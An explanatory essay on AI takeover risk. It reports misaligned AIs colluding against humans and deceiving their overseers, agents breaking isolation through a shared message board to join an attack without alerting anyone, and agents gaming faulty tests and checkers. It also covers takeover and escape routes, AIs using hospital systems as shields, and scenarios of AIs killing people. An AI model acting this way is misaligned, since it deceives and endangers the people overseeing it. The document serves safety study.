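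Carlsmith mentions that liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but he thinks this is too little evidence that they would keep doing so against every possible alternative. Their success may have depended on a need for educated and willing workers, whom a superintelligence could replace.

The calculation fails if one attack can decide the outcome. An AI with 1% of resources might need only one disease that people can't stop, and the aligned side's extra factories might not save them. Ruthlessness also matters more when the small growth advantage it provides lasts for decades. The claim that the less scrupulous AI usually wins is therefore most plausible when the two sides start equal or a surprise attack is likely to succeed. It is much less plausible when the aligned side has a large lead, can detect attacks, and acts before its rival catches up.

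### Harm to people caught in the conflict

People could suffer terribly even if the aligned AI won. The most destructive option Vermeer considers is exploding nuclear weapons in space to produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. He calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 explosions. The pulses could severely damage power grids, but data centres might survive because their walls would provide some shielding. People might lose the electricity they needed to live and fight back while the AI kept running. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

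Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but it would disrupt many services people depend on. Defensive AIs could target the rogue AI more precisely, though Vermeer warns that people might lose control of them too. Digital vermin would compete with legitimate users for computing power on any machine they entered. He suggests giving them an off switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it to disable them.

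A misaligned AI could exploit an aligned AI's efforts to avoid harming bystanders. For example, it might run copies of itself on the computers that control hospitals or water supplies, so that nobody could attack it without endangering patients or cutting off drinking water. The aligned AI would then have to choose between harming people now and giving the misaligned AI more time.

Acting early is the best way to avoid this choice. Closing one data centre before an AI escapes from it might cost a company a lot of money, but it would do far less harm than shutting down the world's communications later. However, drastic action is harder to justify before a threat is obvious, and people who act early will sometimes close down harmless projects.

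### Who directs the aligned AI

An AI strong enough to stop every dangerous rival could also help its owners rule everyone else. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that the people controlling a dominant aligned AI could take power secretly or manipulate the public into accepting them as leaders. They doubt that anybody can be trusted with so much power. If several people had access to such an AI, any one of them might try to use it against the others.

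A would-be dictator needs an AI that reliably follows orders, and alignment makes that possible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason. They think AIs could in principle be made safer without increasing that risk, but this would also require good governance and technical measures such as making AIs harder to misuse.

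A dictatorship of this kind would not be an AI takeover, because humans would still be in charge. But it could be almost as bad for everyone except the rulers. It might also last longer than past dictatorships, because past dictators needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to cooperate, while an aligned AI could do those jobs and would obey.

The danger is greatest when the aligned side relies on preventing rivals from existing. To be sure nobody is building a misaligned AI, the authorities might have to monitor every large computer in the world and be able to shut any of them down. Carlsmith believes the best futures probably require some limits on competition, but he worries that attempts to impose them could lead to totalitarian rule or a world that stops learning and changing.

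Government control would give the AI more legal authority to stop dangerous projects, but it would also give the government a great advantage over its political opponents. A country could require several independent bodies, such as the courts and the legislature, to approve the AI's most powerful actions. That would make it harder for one leader to seize power, but could slow the response to a misaligned AI that needed only a few days to attack.

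## Whether AIs would side with one another against humans

Having many AIs might protect people, because at least one might be aligned and warn them about the others. This safeguard fails if all the AIs are misaligned for the same reason. It could also fail if AIs with different goals decide they would do better by joining forces against humans.

### Many AIs with the same flaw

Training a leading AI costs far more than running one. Once a company has trained a model, the company can run a huge number of copies, and most customers will rent a copy instead of training their own model. If the original is misaligned, the copies will be too. Customers often train their copy a little further for a particular job, but that may change its skills without changing its goals.

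Models from different companies could also share flaws. Failed training runs are expensive, so a company trying to catch up has good reason to copy a method that has already worked. Companies also use their current AIs to help build the next ones, and this could pass a flaw from one generation to another.

AIs trained with the same method might still end up with different goals. Some researchers expect failed alignment to leave an AI with a more or less random goal, so AIs from separate training runs would have different goals. Others expect a given method to produce much the same mistake every time, such as a goal that is simpler than the intended one but earns the same rewards. In that case, AIs could have similar goals without ever having been in contact.

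Järviniemi and colleagues found that today's models behave differently from one another in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. But such tests can't show whether these models would have different goals if they were much more capable.

Even copies of one AI may not be on the same side. If each copy wants as much money as possible for itself, the copies are competitors. They share an aim only if they care about the state of the world, for example if they want it to contain as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them.

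### The case for collusion

If AIs end up with conflicting goals, people could try to exploit the conflict by rewarding each AI for reporting the others. An AI that wants paperclips has no loyalty to one that wants staples, but both might prefer a future without humans in charge. If they took over together and tossed a coin for the universe, each would have a 50% chance of getting everything it wanted. If they kept informing on each other, humans might eventually replace them both. They would have something to gain from a deal unless their goals were exact opposites, as they would be if one wanted as many paperclips as possible and the other as few as possible.

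Rivals have often cooperated against a third party. European powers fought one another for centuries but still divided up much of Africa. A people who offered to help one colonial power against another was at a disadvantage, because the two powers talked to each other more often and understood each other better. The second power could find out about the offer and make a better one. Superintelligences could likewise negotiate with one another much faster than with humans. The comparison is imperfect because people can choose which AIs to build, what to tell them and which ones can communicate, while Africans had no such control over the colonial powers.

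Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expect AIs to collude once they are smart enough to matter. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The sociopaths start out in rival factions, and the children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. This arrangement lasts only until the sociopaths can take the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger would be especially great if people asked misaligned AIs to figure out how to build an aligned superintelligence. Success would permanently end the AIs' chance of controlling the universe, so they would look hardest for a way to cooperate when the work was almost finished.

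AIs that respected one another's property wouldn't have to respect ours. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his hens. Similarly, an AI could take what humans own without giving other AIs any reason to distrust it.

AIs might not need laws at all. Wei Dai, who also raised objections to Christiano's strategy-stealing argument, suggests in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that they could merge into a single agent. Suppose one AI scores every possible outcome with a function U₁ and another with U₂. They could build a successor that maximises

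w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

and hand over all their resources to it. The weight w, a number between 0 and 1, would depend on how strong each AI was. They would have to write the agreement carefully. If the successor valued a paperclip and a staple equally but paperclips took slightly less steel, it would never make a staple. The AI that wanted staples might therefore insist on a fixed share of the steel.

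The economist Robin Hanson had argued that humans could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans. Dai concludes that merged AIs would have no use for such laws. Dai also concludes that merging could put aligned AIs at a disadvantage. An AI that lets people change it or shut it down can't merge with one that doesn't, so it would miss out on whatever the others gained. Aligned AIs could still cooperate through contracts and courts, but that might be slower.

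### Whether AIs could trust one another

Each AI in a plot against humans has to worry that another will report the plot. Suppose 20 AIs plan a takeover that is certain to succeed if none of them reports it, and each would get 5% of all resources. Humans offer 1% to any AI that reports the plot, and the plotters get nothing if it fails. An AI that values resources linearly has to estimate how likely each of the other 19 is to report it.

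| Chance that each of the others talks | Chance that all 19 stay silent | Expected share from joining | Share from reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 1% | 83% | 4.1% | 1% |

The AI should report the plot in the first case and join it in the second. If it knew that one of the other AIs was aligned, it should always report, because the plot would fail. An AI whose goal needed only 1% of resources should report in both cases, as long as it trusted humans to reward it. It would then be certain of getting enough, compared with an 83% chance if it joined the plot.

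Copies of one AI might trust each other more easily than strangers would. If two copies have the same information and face the same choice, they will decide the same way, so neither has to fear being the only one to keep its promise. Some theorists expect this to work for superintelligences with different designs too, because good reasoners would arrive at similar methods and could predict one another. That is much more speculative, since even perfect reasoners can know different things. Two copies can also know different things after spending a week on different jobs.

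Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs could inspect each other's minds to check for honesty. If that proved too hard, they could jointly supervise the construction of a third AI that they both trusted. Humans couldn't take part in such a deal, because they wouldn't be able to tell an honest design from a trick.

The forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's code to humans trying to build trust by looking at each other's MRI scans. A modern AI consists of a vast number of numerical settings, with no written list of goals for another AI to read or combine with its own. An AI could also show its partner a doctored copy of itself. An AI that broke an agreement might avoid punishment by copying itself to computers its former partners didn't know about, which no human can do.

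A superintelligence might eventually overcome these problems. But a method for reading an AI's goals would also let humans find out which AIs were misaligned. They would have to be careful about using an AI to do the reading, since it might lie about what it found. AIs that come before such a method exists are the most likely to deceive humans without being able to trust one another, and people may have the best chance of turning these AIs against each other.

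### How to make collusion fail

The engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that people can prevent AIs from colluding by choosing the conditions they work in. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, lists six conditions that help collusion and six that disrupt it:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few AIs have to take part | Many AIs have to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | It fails unless all of them join |
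| The AIs have similar histories and aims | They have different histories and opposing aims |
| Any two of them can communicate freely | Information passes only through limited channels |
| They interact repeatedly and see what the others do | Each makes a single decision and sees little of the others |
| They all know these facts about their situation | They don't know the facts that matter for a plot |

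For example, people who wanted to secure a power grid could ask several different AIs for plans and ask others to find faults in them. None of the AIs would remember previous questions, and each would know only what it needed for its task. An AI that wrote a dangerous plan could deceive people only if every critic overlooked the danger without having agreed with it to do so.

Drexler points out that companies have commercial reasons to work this way, because competing proposals and independent critics produce better answers. But they also have reasons to do the opposite. An agent is often more useful if it remembers its earlier work and can communicate freely with other agents, and companies already run large teams of such agents.

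People who expect collusion also worry that a less careful company will build a more capable AI without these restrictions. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler proposes using superintelligent but untrusted systems to prepare for this. Some would devise attacks and others would look for ways to stop those attacks, so that people could build defences in advance. Whether this worked would depend on how much time people had before somebody built the unrestricted AI.

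An aligned AI would be an excellent critic of other AIs. Joining a plot against humans would defeat its own purpose, so offering it a share of the universe wouldn't keep it quiet. The plotters could try to hide the plot from it, but they would need to know which AIs are aligned. A misaligned AI that pretends to be aligned to fool humans may also fool other misaligned AIs, so trying to recruit any AI risks revealing the plot to an aligned one.

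If no AI is aligned, people have to rely on what they can offer an AI to inform on the others. They can offer a lot at present, because they control the computers, electricity and legal system that AIs depend on. But the AI also has to believe that people will keep their promise, and that they will still be able to once much stronger AIs exist. According to Salib and Goldstein (2026), existing law gives AIs little reason to believe this. They argue that humans and misaligned AIs are likely to end up in a conflict where each side's best strategy is to permanently disempower the other. An AI that expects humans to try to disempower it may prefer to risk siding with other AIs.

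### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how quickly AIs can start working together without permission. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

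OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Many exercises turned out to be impossible. Some agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for others in a shared software system. About 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

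The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. One assigned work that eventually involved hundreds of others. Agents agreed on rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing plans, though they didn't always follow them. After some cases of mistaken identity, a few began signing their messages cryptographically. Signatures can prove who sent a message, but they don't solve the harder problem of knowing whether the sender will keep its promises.

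Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Several had already concluded they would fail, so they had little to lose. But the investigators also found agents helping others simply because they saw them as peers.

The investigators used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, counting every reason an agent mentioned. The AI classified 97 agents as interested in the scoring system and 21 as interested in helping their peers or the group. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

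Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. The investigators describe one that refused to take part. They found no agent that tried to alert a human, and at most six that considered it. People therefore can't assume AIs will report one another just because they know something is wrong.

The Cooperative AI Foundation cautions in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents probably wouldn't have found the message board if they hadn't already been exploring ways to cheat. The agents that joined were therefore not a typical sample of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and more honest agents may never have had anything to report. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain why they accepted instructions from strangers.

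The attack is weaker evidence about alliances between AIs with conflicting goals. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single internal model, and nearly all wanted the same information. They could communicate freely and see what the others were doing, so most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion were present. None had to share gains with a rival that might later turn against it. The attack also wasn't a plan to take power from humans. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often thought about getting past automated checks but seldom about hiding from people.

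### How cheating spreads

AIs can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without any agreement. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty and would fail a correct program. An agent could pass only by writing code to trick the faulty test, though its instructions forbade this. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

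In Vaid's experiments, only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected reduced cheating but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

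Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared, the proportion of cheats had risen from 11% to 30% in networks where the honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

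The cheating carried over to new work only in some conditions. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference almost disappeared. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

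These agents weren't plotting together, and they gained nothing by helping one another cheat. Seeing a cheat accepted may have shown them a method that worked or made cheating seem permitted. A superintelligence with firm long-term goals might not be influenced by what other AIs did. But the experiments show that agents that behave well separately can start misbehaving after they see one another's work, so a company that tested each of them alone could miss the problem.

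The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so one company's models aren't always more honest. Because models differ in this way, mixing them could stop some bad behaviour from spreading to every AI in a team.

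Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by warning others. In the large networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings about the faulty test, compared with 30% without them. In smaller teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, with 82% of agents cheating even after a warning.

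A Google DeepMind study of 100 AI agents working on mathematical proofs had a similar result. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a way to make the automatic checker accept false proofs. The system then saved these proofs in a library that the other agents used for ideas. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, the technology site tbreak reports. They audited the false proofs, warned their peers and filed complaints, but they couldn't remove the proofs or stop the cheating agents. An aligned superintelligence that discovered a plot could be just as ineffective if the people it warned couldn't check its claim or shut down the plotters in time.

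## When a misaligned AI might settle for less than everything

A misaligned AI that isn't sure of defeating humans and their AIs could offer to settle for a limited share of resources. A lasting settlement would prevent a universal takeover even if nobody fixed the AI's goals. Countries with conflicting aims usually avoid war because it would badly damage both sides, and an AI might reason the same way.

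### What both sides gain from a deal

In the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995, two sides dispute a pot of resources. They can agree to divide it or fight for the whole pot, but fighting destroys part of it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this model to AIs whose goals conflict with those of humans.

Suppose an AI would win a war with probability 0.9, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 0.05 of the total in the fighting, whoever won. The AI can expect 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 from fighting, and humans can expect 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. The AI should therefore accept any deal that gives it more than 0.85, and humans should accept any deal that leaves them more than 0.05, which means the AI gets less than 0.95. Any split that gives the AI between 0.85 and 0.95 is better for both sides than war.

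More generally, if the AI's chance of winning is p and war costs the AI c₁ and humans c₂, both sides prefer a deal when

p − c₁ < AI's share < p + c₂.

The width of this range is c₁ + c₂, the total cost of the war. As long as fighting destroys something and both sides agree on the odds, some deal is better for both than war. But the deal reflects each side's strength, so humans who would probably lose a war can't expect much from a deal.

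Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs about as powerful as humanity. He thinks the model is of little use for predicting what a vastly stronger AI would do, because such an AI would lose almost nothing by fighting. If an AI had a 99.99% chance of winning and would lose only a hundred-thousandth of the total by going to war, it would offer humans at most 0.011%. That share of the reachable universe would be far more than people have now, but 0.011% of Earth's land would be smaller than Kuwait. People would therefore do much better if the AI was mainly interested in space.

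### How hidden strength and growing power prevent a deal

The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose a war would lose each side the equivalent of 0.05 of the resources at stake. The AI correctly puts its chance of winning at 0.9, but humans put it at 0.5. The AI won't accept a share below 0.85. Humans expect 0.45 from a war, so they won't let the AI have more than 0.55. No division satisfies both, so they fight a war they could have avoided if humans had known how strong the AI was. With these losses, a deal becomes impossible once the AI's estimate of its chances is more than 0.1 higher than the humans' estimate.

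Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common. Nobody has fought a war against AIs, and an AI's test scores don't show how likely it would be to win one. Some weapons, such as engineered diseases, would also harm only one side. Many people may not see an AI as something they could bargain with.

The AI could try to prove its strength, but the proof might make it weaker. For example, if it planned to exploit a flaw in the power grid, revealing the flaw would let people repair it. Claiming to be strong wouldn't convince people, because a weak AI has just as much reason to say so. An AI that has spent years pretending to be aligned would also expose itself by asking for a deal.

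An AI's growing power can prevent a deal even when both sides know exactly how strong they are. Suppose humans and an AI have a pot worth 1 to divide this year and another worth 1 next year, and whoever wins a war this year gets both. The AI's chance of winning is 0.3 now but will be 0.9 next year. Each side still loses 0.05 by fighting.

If humans attack now, they can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.05 = 1.35. If they wait, the AI will be strong enough next year to insist on at least 0.85, leaving humans at most 0.15. Even if the AI let them have everything this year, they would get at most 1.15 in total, so they do better by attacking.

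Both sides would be better off if the AI promised to take just 0.3 each year and kept its promise. Humans would get 1.4 in total, and the AI would get 0.6 instead of the 0.55 it can expect from a war this year. But next year the AI could break its promise and expect 0.85 from fighting. Humans know this, so they have no reason to believe the promise.

Goldstein mentions a similar case from human history, Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming a more dangerous enemy. An AI could gain power much faster than any country has, especially if it improves itself. Goldstein cites Fearon's later finding that rational opponents may be able to keep the peace by bargaining when power shifts gradually, and concludes that sudden jumps in ability are among the most dangerous changes.

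The AI might also be the side with less time, for example if its developers were about to replace it with a stronger, aligned model. It couldn't rely on people to keep a bargain once the new model could defeat it.

Some terms of a deal between humans and an AI would change which side is stronger. If an AI accepts an off switch, humans can defeat it more easily and demand more from it later. An AI allowed to improve itself can demand more from humans. Goldstein thinks compromise on such terms is unusually difficult because even a limited concession weakens one side in the next negotiation.

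He suggests measuring AIs' abilities better and limiting how fast they grow. The limit would have to apply to aligned AIs too, or a misaligned AI would expect them to overtake it. He also suggests giving AIs their own territory, possibly in Antarctica. Human armies sometimes spare each other's cities, partly because both sides have cities to lose. AIs may have none, and their data centres may be inside ours. If war broke out anyway, a border that both sides recognised might help them limit it.

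### A ruler with a stake in human output

An AI that nobody could trust to keep a promise might still leave people with a lot if it benefited from their work. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) imagines an AI that cares nothing about humans but needs their zinc to make paperclips. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson examines what happens as people's position gets worse.

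While people can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or cutting its electricity, it will buy the zinc rather than steal it as long as it expects harsh enough punishment for theft. But people will punish a theft only if that leaves them better off than tolerating it, so the AI could get away with stealing amounts too small to be worth punishing.

If the AI is too strong to punish, people may be able to move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. The first AI then has to limit its demands or lose future output. This protection disappears if the AIs collude, and it is weak if no rival has any use for human workers.

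Thompson next supposes that one AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. He uses the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in what his subjects produce. A robber passing through a village has no reason to leave anything behind, but a king who takes everything will have little to tax next year.

Let S be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, T what it gets in each year that it taxes people, and s what it gets in each year after production has collapsed. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures the AI's patience. At 0.9, for example, 10 units of zinc next year are worth as much to it as 9 units now. Taxing people forever is worth

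T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ),

while taking everything is worth

S + δs / (1 − δ).

The AI does at least as well by taxing if

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

Suppose an AI can either tax people for 6 a year or take everything, which gives it 10 once and then 1 a year after the collapse. It will tax people if its discount factor is at least (10 − 6) / (10 − 1) = 4/9, or about 0.44. At 0.5, taxing is worth 12 and taking everything is worth 11, while at 0.4, taxing is worth 10 and taking everything is worth about 10.7.

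A discount factor of 4/9 is very low for an annual decision, since the AI would value next year's income less than half as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be far more patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that giving AIs only short-term goals could make them more destructive rulers. Such AIs might be less interested in ruling, as Grace's chess player suggests, but the warning matters if one gains power anyway.

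In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI will have only one chance to take anything. It would steal any surplus people produced, so they produce only what they need to survive. The AI can then get more zinc only by paying them in advance. It will pay if βE is at least I, where E is the value of the trade to the AI, I is the value of ignoring people and looking for resources elsewhere, and β discounts for the wait for delivery. For example, if trading is worth 5 and ignoring people is worth 3, β must be at least 0.6. The idea comes from Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

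Thompson concludes that people would lose everything only if the AI had no patience and they could neither punish it nor escape to another one. He accepts that an AI with a stake in human output might still enslave people, but he expects a patient one to give them food, education and healthcare if these increase what they produce.

### When machines can replace human workers

The calculation depends heavily on the AI getting only 1 a year after it takes everything. That figure is low because Thompson assumes the AI relies on people to make zinc. A superintelligence could eventually build machines to mine it, using the land and electricity that people had needed. The table keeps the other two payoffs at 10 and 6 and varies only what the AI can earn without people.

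| AI's yearly income without people | Discount factor needed for it to keep taxing |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least 0.44 |
| 3 | At least 0.57 |
| 5 | At least 0.80 |
| 6 or more | No amount of patience is enough |

Patience can even make the AI more dangerous. Suppose that after taking everything it gets 1 a year for ten years while it builds machines, and 20 a year from then on. With a discount factor of 0.5, this plan is worth about 11 and taxing people is worth 12, so the AI prefers to tax them. With a discount factor of 0.95, the plan is worth about 245, compared with 120 for taxing, so the AI gets rid of people for the sake of what the machines will produce later. It could do even better by taxing people while it built the machines and taking everything once the machines were ready.

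Thompson defends his assumption with the economic idea of comparative advantage. An AI could be better than humans at everything and still leave zinc mining to them, because it could use its processing power for something more valuable, such as designing spacecraft. This is a good reason to trade with people if the AI has a fixed amount of processing power and people don't use resources it wants. But an AI can build more computers, and people take up space and energy. Suppose the land that feeds a miner could instead hold solar panels that power a robot that mines ten times as much zinc. The AI would lose most of what the land could produce by leaving the miner there, even if it used all its current processing power to design spacecraft. Nate Soares suggests in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the AI could instead use a drone that needs no payment, and have extra fuel for its space probes.

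Thompson suggests that if a self-sufficient AI's activities happen to harm people, they might pay it to cause less harm. He points out that the worse the harm, the more reason they have to pay. But they would also need something the AI wanted and couldn't simply take.

His argument is therefore strongest while the AI still depends on people to run mines, chip factories and power stations. This dependence could last for years, giving people time to learn how to align AIs or to set up a lasting agreement. The argument gives little reason to expect people to be safe once machines can do all this work and the AI is strong enough to take their land.

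### Whether a victorious AI would spare people

An AI that had no use for people might still let them live because doing so would use so few of its resources. The AI would already have won, and people would have no way to defend their share, so this would not be a settlement in the usual sense. Sparing humanity also wouldn't prevent a universal takeover, since the AI could still control almost everything else in the reachable universe.

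Soares doubts that an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind. Christiano, replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, agreed that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance closer to 50% than 99%. He guessed that an AI would gain only about a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. An AI with even a very slight preference for keeping people alive might accept that delay.

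Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a superintelligence wouldn't spare Earth just because doing so would take few of its resources. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would give up about 0.000000045% of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap that moved with Earth and let sunlight reach it. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and says Arnault would refuse. With a fixed gap around Earth's whole orbit, the AI would give up about 100,000 times as much energy, but still only 0.004% of the total.

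The comparison with Arnault shows that an AI wouldn't spare people just because it was rich. But rich people spend small parts of their fortunes on things they care about slightly, such as protecting a rare bird. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a misaligned AI would care about people at all.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI that has taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. The motive might be left over from training, or the AI might expect other powers elsewhere in the universe to reward it. He estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, though the AI might move them into shelters while it boiled the oceans. He thinks that even preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth.

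A small motive could still fail to save people. An AI in a great hurry might not accept a month's delay. Several AIs racing to build industry might each fear falling behind if they made room for people. The AI might also never get round to protecting people because it cared so little about doing so, just as human organisations often neglect easy tasks unrelated to their main work. Greenblatt estimates about a 20% chance that such problems would make a small motive insufficient, which leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough to protect people from the AI's industrial expansion.

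People could also die while the AI was taking over. Suppose an AI values resources linearly and can raise its chance of victory by one percentage point by killing everyone. If sparing them is worth a billionth of all resources to it, the extra chance of winning is worth ten million times as much. A preference this small for keeping people alive would affect the AI's decision only once it was so secure that it gained almost nothing by killing them.

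Allowing for all this, and for a small chance that the AI would want to kill people, Redwood Research's notes put the chance of human extinction after a misaligned takeover at about 25%. Greenblatt expects such a takeover to kill about half of all people on average. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. One commenter accepted much of his reasoning but gave only a 10–15% chance that the AI would care even a little about people. The commenter thought developers who managed to make an AI care about real people in the right way would probably have avoided a takeover. An AI with a distorted version of that concern might prefer simulated humans who constantly praised it.

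### How AI 2027 divides the universe

The two endings of AI 2027, a fictional scenario about the development of superintelligence, show how settlements between AIs could help people or leave them with nothing. They illustrate some of the bargaining problems but are not evidence of what real AIs would do.

In the ending where the United States and China keep racing, both countries' leading AIs are misaligned. The American Agent-5 and the Chinese DeepCent-2 want somewhat different things, but they agree to support each other against humans. They design a successor called Consensus-1 and tell people it will serve both countries, but its goals are a compromise between the two AIs' goals.

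For a while people live in luxury on a generous basic income, although only a few industries still sell anything useful to the robot economy. Consensus-1 builds factories around people until they get too much in its way, then kills them with biological weapons and drones and starts to spread through the solar system. It keeps scans of people's brains, along with bioengineered creatures that resemble humans and approve of everything it does. The two AIs had settled with each other, but people had nothing left to bargain with, and Consensus-1 valued their work less than the land they lived on.

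In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the American company shuts down its misaligned AI and eventually builds an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4. China's AI, DeepCent-2, is still misaligned. It secretly admits this to Safer-4 and asks for a deal. Because Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares so little about Earth that it agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for an extra few percent of space.

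The two AIs don't trust each other, so they design a new AI, again called Consensus-1, whose main goal is to enforce their treaty. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries gradually replace their old chips at the same pace. Once most chips run Consensus-1, neither side can attack without first fighting its own computers. This would solve the problem that a growing AI can't bind its future self, provided that both AIs know how to build a third one that will reliably keep the agreement. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole deal, while DeepCent-2 gives China a false account.

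People get a worse deal in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same forecasting group. Two misaligned AIs think they have only a 10% chance of taking over, but they threaten to try anyway with biological and conventional weapons. Together they get 75% of space, and an aligned AI that represents the United States and its allies gets the other 25%.

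In the bargaining model, an AI with a 10% chance of victory can get 75% only if its opponents expect a war to do them harm worth at least 65% of the total. The scenario's explanation for the uneven split is similar. The aligned AI wants to avoid mass death and prefers a smaller, certain share to the risk of losing everything, while the misaligned AIs are more willing to gamble.

To enforce this treaty, the countries also have to temporarily shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and accept intense surveillance while they make enough of the special chips. The scenario's author thinks the agreement could plausibly have collapsed into a world war at this stage, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model.

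## Expansion beyond Earth and what the silent sky shows

To take over the universe, an AI that ruled Earth would still have to send machines to billions of other galaxies before anyone else could claim them. This takes different abilities from defeating an army, and an AI could have either without the other. For example, it might lose a war on Earth but launch a few probes, and end up with most of the galaxies within reach because nobody followed it.

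### How much an AI could reach

The reachable universe is limited because space is expanding faster and faster. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a light signal sent today could eventually reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5% of those we can observe.

A probe would travel more slowly than light. If its average speed is f times the speed of light, it can get f times as far, and the volume of space within its range depends on the cube of f:

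galaxies within reach ≈ 20 billion × f³

At half the speed of light, an AI could reach about 2.5 billion galaxies. At a tenth, it could reach only 20 million.

Speed therefore matters much more than an early start. Ord estimates that about three galaxies a year move out of reach, or one part in five billion of the total. An AI that waited a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, and one that waited a billion years would lose about 20%. An AI that had taken over Earth could therefore spend thousands of years securing its position before launching anything, with little loss. Christiano thought sparing Earth might delay an AI by a month, which would lose it about one part in 60 billion of the galaxies.

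These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. According to Ord, measurements fit this assumption but don't yet rule out the alternatives. If dark energy thinned out quickly enough as space grew, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies an AI could reach. If it grew denser, it could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and the AI would have less time.

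### What a launch would require

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) give the most detailed plan for reaching other galaxies. They assume that future engineers can automate any task and copy anything that nature already does.

The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into orbit, where it becomes more solar collectors. These beam energy back to Mercury, so the mining speeds up. If each batch of material takes five years to process, the machines use up the planet in about 31 years, most of it in the last four. The result is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of collectors orbiting the Sun.

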